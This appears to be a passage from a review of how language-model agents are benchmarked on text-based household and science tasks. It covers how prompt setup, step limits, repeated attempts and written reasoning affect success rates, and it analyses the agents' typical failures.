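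Xu and colleagues explain this with what they call cognitive bandwidth. A model $M$ has a fixed capacity $B(M)$, and each stage of a decision imposes a load $L$. Reading the situation and the list is one stage, and filling in a template is another. The agent fails when

$$\sum L_{\text{stage}} > B(M).$$

Filling in templates is a heavier burden than reading the list of commands when the list is short, but a lighter one when it has 500 commands. Xu and colleagues present this as a way of thinking about failures rather than a measurement. This is a limitation because, without independent estimates of $L$ and $B$, the inequality can describe any failure after the fact.

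Their follow-up experiment is better evidence that a longer list of commands can hurt an agent, even when the extra entries are irrelevant. They padded ALFWorld's list of about 32 commands with plausible but useless ones until it reached 1,024. The task and the useful commands stayed the same, but success rates fell as the list grew. DeepSeek-R1 still did better with the longest list than with templates. For models that were good at filling in templates, such as Kimi-K2, the list could lose its advantage over templates.

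In ALFWorld, length is probably only part of the explanation. A short list of admissible actions also shows which preconditions hold, whereas an agent with templates has to know them or discover them when a command returns "Nothing happens". Xu and colleagues found more invalid and repeated commands with templates in ALFWorld, which would follow from either explanation. In ScienceWorld, the list is a much weaker hint because the simulator accepts hundreds of pointless commands.

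Several models appear in both this experiment and TALES. Their ALFWorld success rates are startlingly inconsistent.

| Model | TALES: no list, 100 steps | Templates, 30 steps | Full list, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.3% | 16% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.0% | 1% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.0% | 12% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 14% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 27% | 49% |

Even the ranking changes, with GPT-4.1 scoring 83 points above Qwen2.5-7B in TALES but 11 points below it when both use templates. The last two columns come from one experiment, but the first uses different games, a longer limit and a different prompt, and it's hard to say which of these differences matters most. For DeepSeek-R1, TALES also used a second query to turn the model's reasoning into a command, which may have lowered its score. Training widens the range further. After reinforcement learning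 on ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B completed 96.1% of tasks in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026).

A statement like "GPT-4.1 can do household tasks" therefore means almost nothing unless the setup is specified. An agent can score 16% in one setup and 83% in another with no change in its ability to plan.

### Exemplars and step limits

Exemplars can also matter a great deal, as the gap between the best and worst ReAct prompts for PaLM-540B showed. More recently, Qwen3-32B completed 72.4% of the 134 unseen tasks with the ReAct method in the study by Liang and colleagues, but 48.3% of its attempts in TALES, which provides no exemplars. The two tests also use different games, so exemplars may account for only some of the difference.

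The step limit should matter most in ALFWorld, where an agent can use many commands opening drawers. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that automatically revises an agent's prompts and the code around its model. The paper attributes 89% of the failures on the 134 tasks to the agent searching inefficiently or running out of steps. When the system revised an agent that used GPT-5.4, it added a component to manage the step budget in tasks that involve heating, cooling or cleaning.

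More time might not have helped most of these agents. Xu and colleagues chose their limit of 30 steps because they had noticed that attempts rarely succeeded after that point. If that holds for other agents, many attempts that hit a limit of 50 were already repeating actions without progress, and a limit of 100 would mostly add more repetition. Plotting success against the number of steps for the same set of attempts would test this. If the curve is flat well before the limit, the limit isn't the cause of the failures.

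### An average of 80% and what it can hide

All of these numbers are averages. They leave open whether an agent that completes a task once would complete it again.

*Cloud vs. Local Multimodal Models for Embodied Task Planning* (Benke, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested cloud and local models on six ALFWorld tasks, with observations given as text or images. Every reply had to contain exactly one executable action in a strict format. The agents completed the task in 816 of 1,020 attempts (80.0%). Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on local hardware, had the highest success rate. Images did not improve the results.

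Two very different agents could both complete 80% of attempts on average. Suppose each attempts ten tasks five times. The first always completes eight of the tasks and never completes the other two. The second has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt.

| Expected result | Eight tasks always, two never | Every task four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks completed in all five attempts | 80% | 33% |
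| Tasks completed at least once | 80% | almost 100% |
| Tasks with the same result on two attempts | 100% | 68% |

The 33% is $0.8^5$, and the 68% is the chance that two attempts both succeed ($0.8^2$) plus the chance that both fail ($0.2^2$). The second agent is much better for someone who can check the result and try again, while the first is better for someone who needs the same task done every day without supervision, provided they know which two tasks to avoid.

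The first agent probably lacks something specific, such as the rule that it must stand at the microwave to heat an apple. The second agent has everything it needs for every task but sometimes fails anyway, so a failure is weak evidence that it can't plan.

Benke's total isn't enough to tell whether success rates were similar across the six tasks. If each task had 170 attempts, the agents might have completed 136 on every task, or all 170 on four tasks and only 68 on each of the other two. The total also combines several models, so a middling success rate on a task could mean that some models always complete it and others never do.

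Some agents come close to the all-or-nothing pattern, at least across task types. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports a success rate of 20.1% on ALFWorld for ReAct with the model Gemma-4-26B. The agent completed 23 of 24 pick-and-place tasks, 4 of 17 tasks with two objects, and none of the remaining 93, which require cleaning, heating, cooling or examining an object. It probably has a problem with particular commands, since random mistakes would have spread the failures more evenly.

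Measuring reliability directly requires repeated attempts at the same task. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-5.4-mini 15 times on each of 15 ALFWorld tasks. They also ran it once with greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next word.

In that single run, the agent failed 4 of the 15 tasks. But it completed two of those four in at least 10 of its 15 repeated attempts, so half of the tasks that looked hard were ones it usually completes. The single run's 73% success rate was also above the range that the repeated attempts supported, so it overstated how often the agent succeeds overall.

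To estimate the true success rate $\theta$ of each task, Kher and colleagues start with a probability distribution over its possible values and update it after every attempt. If the starting distribution is $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$, then after $r$ successes in $n$ attempts it becomes

$$\text{Beta}(\alpha + r,\; \beta + n - r).$$

Showing that an agent is reliable takes far more attempts than showing that it can do a task. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first attempt. The chance that the true rate is above 90% is then 19% after one success in one attempt, and 81% after 15 successes in 15 attempts.

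From the repeated attempts, Kher and colleagues also estimate, with 90% probability, that the agent completes even the hardest of the 15 tasks at least 3% of the time. None of the tasks appears to be impossible for it, which single attempts could not have established.

The newest models still vary from one attempt to the next, at least on tasks unrelated to household chores. *Unsatz* (2026) describes a test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds that includes repeated attempts. In three rounds on 20 worlds, GPT-6 Astra solved 11, 13 and 13, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 9, 8 and 12. For both models, a further attempt had the same outcome as the first on 78% of worlds. If Astra had the same 60% chance of solving every world, two attempts would agree 52% of the time. If it solved some worlds every time and the others never, they would agree 100% of the time. Astra's 78% is about midway between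 these figures.

In ScienceWorld, Huang and colleagues recorded 64 successes for Astra and nine tasks that it failed on a single attempt. If Astra's results vary as much in ScienceWorld, a second attempt would turn some of those failures into successes and some of the successes into failures.

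## Where multi-step procedures break down

To learn why an agent failed, researchers have to read the transcript and find the step where the attempt went wrong, because a success rate doesn't show this. At every step the agent has to remember the state of the room, decide what to do next, choose an object, type a command that the simulator accepts, and take in the reply. Each of these parts has its own kind of failure. The constructed examples below use the task of heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can.

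| Part of the loop | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the state | Forgotten location or inventory | The agent searches for the apple while holding it |
| Choosing the next subgoal | Wrong order | It throws the apple away before heating it |
| Looking for objects | Unsystematic search | It checks one drawer three times and never opens the fridge |
| Choosing an object | Wrong object | It heats a potato |
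| Typing the command | Invalid command | It tries to heat the apple from the dining table |
| Taking in the reply | Loop | It repeats the rejected command until the steps run out |

A mistake at any of these points can also be irreversible, although the apple task offers no opportunity for one.

Much of the evidence comes from two studies of transcripts. Cui and colleagues read games played by the strongest models in TALES and described the failures they found in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, without counting them. Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, in *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* (2025), built AdventureGame, a text simulation of a six-room home that logs every failed command and every object the agent has seen. The agent has 50 turns to deliver three objects and must type `done` when it believes it has finished. Each of the 14 models played 128 episodes. The models all date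 from early 2025 or before, so the types of failure are more informative today than the rates.

### Commands that the simulator rejects

In one AdventureGame episode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is in the bedroom and needs a mop from the broom closet. It types `go to hallway`, and the simulator replies that the agent can't go there from the bedroom. The agent loses one turn, then goes through the living room to the hallway, takes the mop from the closet, and walks to the pantry one connected room at a time. Jordan and colleagues found navigation errors like this in every model, most often just after the agent had picked up or delivered an object. The better models learned from the reply to move only between connected rooms, while weaker ones repeated the error many times in the same episode.

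ALFWorld's replies are less helpful. In the most common failure that Cui and colleagues describe there, an agent picks up an object only loosely related to its task, then finds the object it needs and tries to take that too. The command fails because the agent's hand is full. Even the best agents often failed to work out that they had to put the first object down.

Malformed commands can stop an agent before the rules of the household matter. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) tried the ReAct method in ALFWorld with DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models repeated malformed commands so often that the paper gives no ReAct score for either. With the researchers' own method, the same models completed 97% and 91% of the tasks, so the problem was probably the command format rather than the tasks.

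Formatting also accounts for a good share of o3-mini's failures in AdventureGame, where it had the highest success rate (73%). It ended 16 episodes by typing `done` when a delivery was missing or wrong. The program aborted another 18, most often because the agent had left out the `>` required before a command. Thirteen of those 18 were in the half of the episodes where the agent also had to write out its next few actions.

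### Too little search, and the wrong shelf

Another AdventureGame task is to put a pillow, a book and a plate on the table. After collecting all three, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B looks into the hallway for the first time and returns to the living room, where it puts everything on a side table and types `done`. All three deliveries are wrong because the target table was in the pantry, which the agent never checked.

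Jordan and colleagues report that most models make this mistake. The researchers separated actions that reveal something new from actions that directly advance the task, and counted how many new facts about the home each agent discovered. The higher-scoring models discovered more, but even large models tended to avoid entering more rooms, especially once they had seen something that resembled the target object.

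An agent can also fail after it has found the right place. In one task, Llama 3.3 70B has to put a book on a shelf. It finds the shelf and examines it with the book in hand, then walks to the kitchen and puts the book on a counter. In its next plan, it writes that the kitchen has no explicit shelf and that the task might count as complete if the book is "in a relatively high place". More searching would not have helped, because the agent had already seen everything it needed.

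In AdventureGame, the `done` command makes such mistakes final. ALFWorld ends an attempt automatically when the goal is met, so an agent that puts a mug on the wrong shelf can keep trying. GPT-4o declared itself finished too early in 41% of its AdventureGame episodes, whereas only 5.5% ended in an abort. An agent in AdventureGame needs to check its work before the last command, a skill that ALFWorld hardly tests.

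### Exploration errors and exploitation errors

The Qwen agent explored too little, and the Llama agent failed to exploit what it had found. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to count both kinds of error from an agent's moves alone. The test environment is a grid map rather than a household. Some squares contain subtasks, and a subtask may require the agent to complete others first. The agent discovers a subtask only by stepping on its square, and because the subtasks have meaningless names, it can't use common sense to guess where they are.

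At each step, a program lists the destinations that would be useful:

- If no known subtask is ready to complete, the agent has to explore, so the useful destinations are the unvisited squares next to explored ones.
- If the final goal is ready, it is the only useful destination.
- If other subtasks are ready, the agent may go to one of them or explore. Once nothing remains to explore, only the subtasks count.

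A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. This rule is too lenient when there are several destinations, because an agent that wanders back and forth is always approaching one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a measure of staleness,

$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t,$$

which covers the moves since the agent last reached an unvisited square or completed a subtask. Here $c_t$ is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, $e_t$ counts crossings between the same two squares beyond the second, and $n_t$ counts visits to the same square beyond the second. If there are several destinations, a move that raises $S_t$ is an error. An agent pacing between two explored squares can cross twice without penalty, since leaving a dead end requires going back the same way. The third crossing raises $e_t$ from 0 to 1 and counts as an error.

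The program attributes each error to exploration, exploitation or both, depending on which destinations were useful at the time. Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates, compared with 0.6% for exploitation errors.

Those numbers probably understate the importance of exploitation. An agent can only fail to return to a subtask it has already found, so one that explores badly has few chances to make exploitation errors and stays in the phase where exploration errors accumulate. The correlation is therefore partly due to how the tasks work.

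Changing the prompt provides better evidence that exploration itself matters. GPT-4.1 completed 63% of the tasks with the basic prompt, 80% with an added sentence telling it to prioritize exploration, and 50% with one favoring exploitation.

Household tasks differ because the names carry information. When Park and colleagues replaced the meaningless names with steps for cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25%, but it made fewer exploitation errors and more exploration errors. Knowledge of kitchens can guide an agent's search, but it can also lead the agent to settle too early, like the agents that chose the side table.

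Search problems appear in several other settings:

- In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), Qwen3-4B explored without a task and reached on average only 28.5% of the checkpoints in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a crafting game.
- In an abstract task from *Failing to Explore* (2026), where the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve, models often settled on a local peak and spent most of their remaining budget near it.
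- Newer models vary widely. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) has agents uncover a partly hidden image. Claude Fable 5 searched it thoroughly with few revisits, but GPT-5.6 Terra had a revisit rate of 46.1% in one setup, even with a map of where it had been.

Searching well in ALFWorld also means skipping some objects and receptacles. Cui and colleagues found that successful agents worked out which receptacles to visit first, while weaker ones used up their steps on irrelevant objects. An agent that searches everything can run out of steps as easily as one that searches carelessly.

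### Lost facts, misplaced subgoals and loops

One agent lost track of its inventory and wrote that an apple was "already in the microwave" while still holding it, but its next command worked anyway. Mistakes about the state tend to have worse consequences in ScienceWorld. In a typical failure from Cui and colleagues' analysis, the agent words a pick-up command incorrectly, the simulator reports the problem, and the agent leaves the room without trying again. Any later command that needs the object will fail, possibly many steps and several rooms away.

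Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning shows that it often based its actions on outdated facts, especially late in a game. The test setup probably contributed to this by discarding the model's reasoning after each step. The agent could therefore see its past commands but not the conclusions behind them, and its reasoning at one step sometimes contradicted its reasoning at another.

Subgoals in the wrong order are harder to identify because the same command can have several explanations. The ReAct agent that tried to clean a knife at a countertop had skipped the subgoal of going to the sink. It may have forgotten the sink, or it may not have known that cleaning requires one. The transcript is consistent with both explanations, and each would need a different fix.

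Loops often begin with one of the other failures. In ScienceWorld, weaker models that didn't respond to an error message went on to repeat the same few actions, and some repeatedly restarted the game.

A program can detect a loop more easily than the agent can. GiG (Graph-in-Graph), a method developed by Li and colleagues, keeps an updated graph of objects and their locations and adds a warning to the prompt when the agent returns to an earlier state. In Robotouille, a cooking simulation, Qwen3-235B completed 90% of tasks using a version of GiG with the loop warning but without lookahead or examples from past attempts, compared with 74% using ReAct. The improvement can't be attributed to the warning alone, because GiG also gives the model a short description of the current state instead of the full transcript.

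Irreversible mistakes, such as focusing on the wrong object in ScienceWorld, are rarer in these analyses but cost the most.

### Which household tasks fail

Li and colleagues also tested ReAct and GiG on ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks, again with Qwen3-235B. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Task type | ReAct | GiG |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 23 of 24 (96%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
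| Examine in light | 14 of 18 (78%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Heat and place | 13 of 23 (57%) | 22 of 23 (96%) |
| Clean and place | 17 of 31 (55%) | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Pick two and place | 7 of 17 (41%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| Cool and place | 8 of 21 (38%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| All | 82 of 134 (61%) | 130 of 134 (97%) |

With ReAct, the agent completed nearly every task that only required it to find an object and put it somewhere. When it also had to clean, heat or cool the object, its success rate fell to 51%. All of these tasks include a search, so poor search alone can't explain the difference. The extra subgoal requires the agent to visit a second location, satisfy a precondition and remember one more thing.

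Tasks with two objects require no new type of command, yet the agent completed fewer than half of them. After the first delivery, it has to remember that the task isn't finished, recall where it saw a second object, and make another trip. GiG's record of the room would help with this, which may be why its largest gains are on two-object and cooling tasks.

The gap between heating and cooling is odd because the two procedures differ only in the appliance, so an agent that understood both equally well should do equally well at them. With 21 and 23 tasks, the gap could easily be due to chance. But *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), by Xinyu Wang, Hanwei Wu and colleagues, reports an even larger gap for Qwen2.5-7B with ReAct, which completed 58% of heating tasks and 17% of cooling tasks. Other combinations of model and prompt reverse the order. For example,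 Gemini 2.5 Flash did better at cooling (95%) than heating (82%) with ReCAP, a method that organizes subgoals in a tree. Cooling is therefore probably not harder in itself, and the difference seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

### The compounding-error calculation

A popular explanation for failures in long tasks is that small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one error ruins the attempt, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

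$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 6-step task about 89% of the time ($0.98^6$) and a 42-step task about 43% of the time ($0.98^{42}$). The average walkthrough is roughly 6 steps long in ALFWorld and 42 in ScienceWorld. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) makes the related argument that the success of unsystematic search falls exponentially as problems grow. The decline may not be visible until problems pass a certain difficulty.

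By this calculation, agents should do much worse in ScienceWorld. Yet o3 had a higher score there than in ALFWorld at every level of effort on the TALES leaderboard. One reason is partial credit. Suppose ScienceWorld spread its points evenly over 42 steps and the agent stopped earning them after its first error. Its average score would be

$$\frac{1}{42}\sum_{k=1}^{42} 0.98^k \approx 0.67,$$

even though it finished only 43% of the tasks. ALFWorld gives no such credit.

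Partial credit alone doesn't get from 43% to o3's 93%. The calculation also assumes that an error is final, when in practice agents often recover. If an agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, and the step budget leaves room for the repairs, its chance of success becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl[1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr]^n.$$

With $p = 0.98$ and $r = 0.8$, the agent would complete the 42-step task about 85% of the time, nearly twice as often as without repairs. ScienceWorld's more informative error messages should raise $r$. ALFWorld tasks involve more decisions than the walkthroughs suggest, because the agent has to search.

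In one AdventureGame episode, o3-mini recovers after leaving a pillow on a side table by mistake. It finds the correct table in the kitchen, then writes a plan of nine further commands to fetch the pillow and a book from the living room, deliver both and finish with `done`. Every command is valid, although the agent makes two trips when it could have carried both objects in one.

The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently is also doubtful, and AdventureGame allows a rough test of it. If an agent gets a fraction $g$ of its deliveries right and its errors are independent, it should get all three right in a fraction $g^3$ of episodes. The table compares this prediction with the results in the versions without an inventory limit or written plans.

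| Model | Hard tasks: predicted | Hard tasks: actual | Easy tasks: predicted | Easy tasks: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 67% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 75% | 42% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 35% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 38% | 13% | 50% |

Each result comes from only 16 episodes, so small differences are not meaningful. The prediction is fairly accurate for hard tasks, where each object has a different destination, but not for easy tasks, where all three objects go to the same place. In an easy task, an agent that chooses the wrong table gets every delivery wrong, while one that chooses the right table usually gets them all right. Three errors with one cause lower the success rate less than three separate errors, but repeated attempts are less likely to fix them.

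Agents can also carry out long sequences reliably if they don't have to decide what comes next. In the TALES version of Simon Says, the agent receives a list of 100 commands at the start and has to type them in order. Any mistake restarts the game. Nine models earned at least 90% of the points. An agent that got each command right 98% of the time would complete 90 commands without a mistake only about 16% of the time, so these models must be far more reliable than that at following a known procedure. Their failures in household and science tasks must mostly come from working out the procedure and keeping track of the world.

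In Robotouille, success falls faster with recipe length than it would if every step were equally reliable. Qwen3-235B with ReAct completed 55 of 60 attempts at recipes of 10 to 24 steps, which corresponds to about 99.5% reliability per step. At that reliability, it would complete about 76% of attempts at the four recipes of 36 to 63 steps, but it completed 19 of 40 (48%). Longer recipes have more ingredients, and some require two dishes, so their steps may be harder. The growing transcript may also make each step less reliable, since ReAct's prompts averaged about 57,000 tokens (word fragments) per step, compared with 12,000 for GiG. On the longest recipe, the same model succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts with ReAct and in all 10 with GiG.

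## Whether writing thoughts improves success in household tasks

Many of the failures in these transcripts look preventable. An agent that writes "I have the apple and still need to heat it" before its next command should be less likely to forget the apple or skip the microwave. Yao and colleagues found that PaLM-540B did better when its exemplars included thoughts. That comparison doesn't show which aspect of the thoughts helped, or whether other models would benefit.

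### Twelve changes to the ReAct prompt

Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University examined the ReAct prompt in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They asked whether alternating thoughts with commands matters, whether the content of the thoughts matters, and how closely the exemplars have to resemble the task. They edited only the exemplars, so the agent still wrote its own thoughts, which tended to copy the ones in the prompt.

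One experiment tested the position of thoughts by combining all the thoughts in an exemplar into one at the start. The agent can't know at that point where anything is, so "Now I find a spraybottle (2)" became "Once I find a spraybottle". A second version also replaced the names of objects and locations with phrases like "the object" and "the desired location".

One version tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered by replacing each thought with placebo advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. Another kept the thoughts but reversed the order of their sentences. Two more added failed commands to the examples, one without explanation and the other with a thought explaining each failure, such as "Nothing happens because I do not have apple 3".

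The other six versions changed how well the exemplars matched the task. One renamed 36 objects and places, for example calling a microwave an oven. Another moved the goal to a different place and added pointless repeat visits. A third showed the shortest possible solution, as if the agent had already known where to look. The last three included exemplars from other task types.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
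|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| One thought at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| One thought at the start, no names | 41% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Sentences reversed | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30% | 50% |
| Failed commands | 43.3% | 47% | 50% | 53.3% |
| Failed commands, explained | 41.6% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 30% |
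| Synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50% |
| Different goal location, repeat visits | 30% | 42.5% | 23.3% | 46.6% |
| Shortest solution | 20.1% | 39.5% | 50% | 43.3% |
| Six exemplars, one per task type | 32% | too long | 23.3% | 50% |
| One of two from another type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60% |
| Both from another type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

According to the paper, the GPT-3.5 models attempted all 134 unseen tasks. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4 and Opus on only 60, ten of each type.

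All three OpenAI models did better with one thought at the start than with thoughts throughout. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate rose from 27.6% to 46.6%, and with placebo thoughts it still completed 30% of tasks. But when both examples in the prompt came from another task type, every model's success rate fell to between 0% and 6.6%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the thoughts contribute little and that the models succeed by approximate retrieval. Approximate retrieval is a heuristic policy in which a model copies and adapts a similar solution from the prompt.

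The command right after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku. Without the matching rates for commands that did not follow a thought, these figures can't show whether thinking made the commands better or worse.

### Missing commands and small samples

The collapse in the last row of the table probably has a simpler cause as well. The ReAct prompt doesn't list ALFWorld's commands, so the agent has to learn them from the exemplars. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a revised version of the study, shows which exemplars were paired with each type of task. For a heating task, the agent saw two pick-and-place solutions, which contain no heating command. For a cooling task, it saw solutions that place two objects without cooling either. At least four of the six pairings leave out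 a command that the task requires. An agent could understand that it has to heat the apple, type `turn on microwave 1`, and get only the reply "Nothing happens".

The synonym test has a similar flaw. The researchers seem to have used an automatic find-and-replace that also changed letters inside other words. Their printed exemplar has `oballpointpen refrigerator 1` instead of `open refrigerator 1`, and "saucepanato" instead of "potato". GPT-3.5-Turbo's 1.6% may therefore come from copying a command that doesn't exist. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Opus lost little or nothing with the same exemplars.

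Two smaller tests avoid the problem of missing commands. When GPT-3.5-Instruct had to place two objects but its exemplars placed only one, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%, even though both tasks use the same commands. Its success rate on pick-and-place tasks fell from 18% to 0% when the exemplars showed heating tasks, which include every command it needed. These results are much better evidence that the model was copying a solution, though they cover only one model, which is now very old.

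Of the models tested, Opus provides the strongest evidence against the claim that the content of thoughts hardly matters. It completed 34 of 60 tasks with ordinary thoughts and 18 of 60 with placebos. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The content therefore probably mattered for Opus, the model that made the best use of the standard prompt.

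Most other differences in the GPT-4 and Opus columns are too small to interpret, because with 60 tasks the margin of error can reach 13 percentage points. The intervals in the revised paper are too narrow. For Opus with placebos, the paper gives 21% to 39%, which would be right for 100 tasks. For 60 tasks, the interval should be about 18% to 42%.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's large improvement over standard ReAct, from 27.6% to 46.6%, may compare scores from different sets of tasks. The 27.6% matches 37 successes out of 134, but no whole number of successes out of 134 gives 46.6%, while 28 out of 60 does. GPT-3.5-Instruct's improvement is easier to trust because its scores match 60 and 83 successes out of 134.

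### What the 2025 version changed

The revised paper also tests exemplars with the same commands but no thoughts, a comparison missing from the first version. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed 42 of 60 tasks without thoughts and 16 with them. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did better without thoughts, while GPT-3.5-Instruct and Opus did better with them.

Part of GPT-4's large drop may come from the step budget. The ReAct program counts each thought as one of the agent's 50 steps, so an agent that writes many thoughts has fewer steps left for commands. Thoughts can also lead an agent to reject a correct action. Bhambri and colleagues print a failed run in which the agent has a pencil and needs to put it on a shelf. It writes that shelf 1 is empty, so it needs to find another one. Then it rejects shelf 2 because it already holds a mug. Many thoughts later, it is considering the desk. The agent completed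 the same task when all the guidance was in one thought at the start.

GPT-3.5-Instruct's reported score with standard ReAct also changed from 44.7% to 50.7% in the second version, while its scores with the edited prompts stayed the same. All four prompts that change the content of thoughts now score below the standard prompt for this model. The paper still states that exemplars with failures improve the performance of the GPT models, but this is no longer true of GPT-3.5-Instruct. The two versions also differ on which GPT-4 model produced the original scores. The first lists them under the June 2023 model, and the second lists the same results under the March 2023 model.

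The revision adds a second environment, WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find a product that fits a description. No model completed more than 9% of these tasks with any prompt. For the models that attempted only 50 tasks, the difference between 4% and 8% is two tasks, so the WebShop results are weak evidence on whether writing thoughts helps or hurts.

Two newer models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, completed no ALFWorld tasks with any version of the prompt, including the one without thoughts. Llama repeated incorrect commands until it ran out of steps. GPT-4o kept explaining why its last command had failed instead of giving the next one in the required format. The researchers chose not to write a parser that accepted looser formatting, because the other models hadn't had one.

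### The same models in a different setup

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) tested the same two models on the 134 unseen tasks, and GPT-4o completed 85.1% of them with ReAct. GPT-4o did not learn to plan between the two tests, so its earlier score of 0% must have been due to the setup.

They used three prompts, which explicitly instructed the agent to write only a command, a thought before every command, or a plan at the first step followed by commands alone. Each prompt included one example with thoughts in the matching places. They also tested Qwen3-8B with its built-in thinking mode switched off, because very long reasoning often kept the model from producing a proper command.

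The third prompt closely resembles the "one thought at the start" version from the earlier study, so the results fit in one table. The first four rows are from Bhambri and colleagues, and the other five from Kim and colleagues.

| Model | No thoughts | One thought at the start | Thoughts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% | 46.6% | 27.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0% | 61.9% | 50.7% |
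| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3% | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 30.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | not tested | 65.7% |

All five models in the newer study completed more tasks when they wrote thoughts throughout than when they wrote none. Llama 3.1 70B completed 37 more. The other four completed between 7 and 13 more each, a gain that could be luck in any one model but probably isn't in all four.

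The two studies had similar results on where to place thoughts. Seven of the eight models with results in all three columns did at least as well with one thought at the start as with thoughts throughout. This makes sense in ALFWorld, where a plan for any of the six task types fits in a sentence or two and rarely needs revision.

Weak models have more trouble with ScienceWorld's longer tasks. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 14.2% of 211 tasks without thoughts, 14.7% with a plan at the start and 27.5% with thoughts throughout. GPT-4o did about equally well with a plan at the start (55.0%) and with thoughts throughout (55.9%), compared with 50.2% without thoughts. Kim and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble remembering and following their first plan. These success rates are somewhat generous because they count any score of at least 0.7 as a success. Kim and colleagues used this threshold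 because the simulator sometimes signaled success when a task was incomplete.

Thoughts also seem to cause some failures. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each failed some ALFWorld tasks only without thoughts and others only with them, as ReAct agents. GPT-4o failed 32 tasks without thoughts and 20 with them, so its first group is larger by 12. Thoughts did not cause every failure in the second group, since an agent can also get different results when it attempts the same task twice in the same way.

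### How a thought redirects the next command

To see how thoughts affect behavior, Kim and colleagues measured how evenly Llama 3.1 8B spread its probability over possible commands. The measure is entropy,

$$H_t = -\sum_{a \in A} \pi(a \mid c_t) \log \pi(a \mid c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the text the agent has before it chooses a command, including the thought if there is one. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain, and it grows as the agent divides its probability among more commands. Averaged over all steps of the 134 tasks, it was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithm is natural, that is like going from a choice among 3.4 equally likely commands to a choice among 1.35.

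The agent thus became far more decisive, but its success rate rose only from 21.6% to 29.1%. This could happen if thoughts often name the next command. Once an agent has written that it needs to go to the microwave, it has little left to decide, but it can write that thought out of habit just as it can choose a command out of habit.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of thoughts directly, using the task of heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. They stopped the agent when it was holding the apple at an open microwave, gave it different thoughts, and recorded the probability of each next command. With no thought, heating the apple was already the most likely command, though putting it down or walking away also had some probability. A thought about heating the apple made that command even more likely. Inserting a suggestion to cool the apple in the microwave, or the sentence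 "I ate a hotdog this morning", made unsuitable commands more likely.

The researchers changed only the thought, so it must have caused the difference. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models ignore what they write. But the result comes from one moment in one task with a small model, so it doesn't show how often thoughts change what an agent does over a whole attempt.

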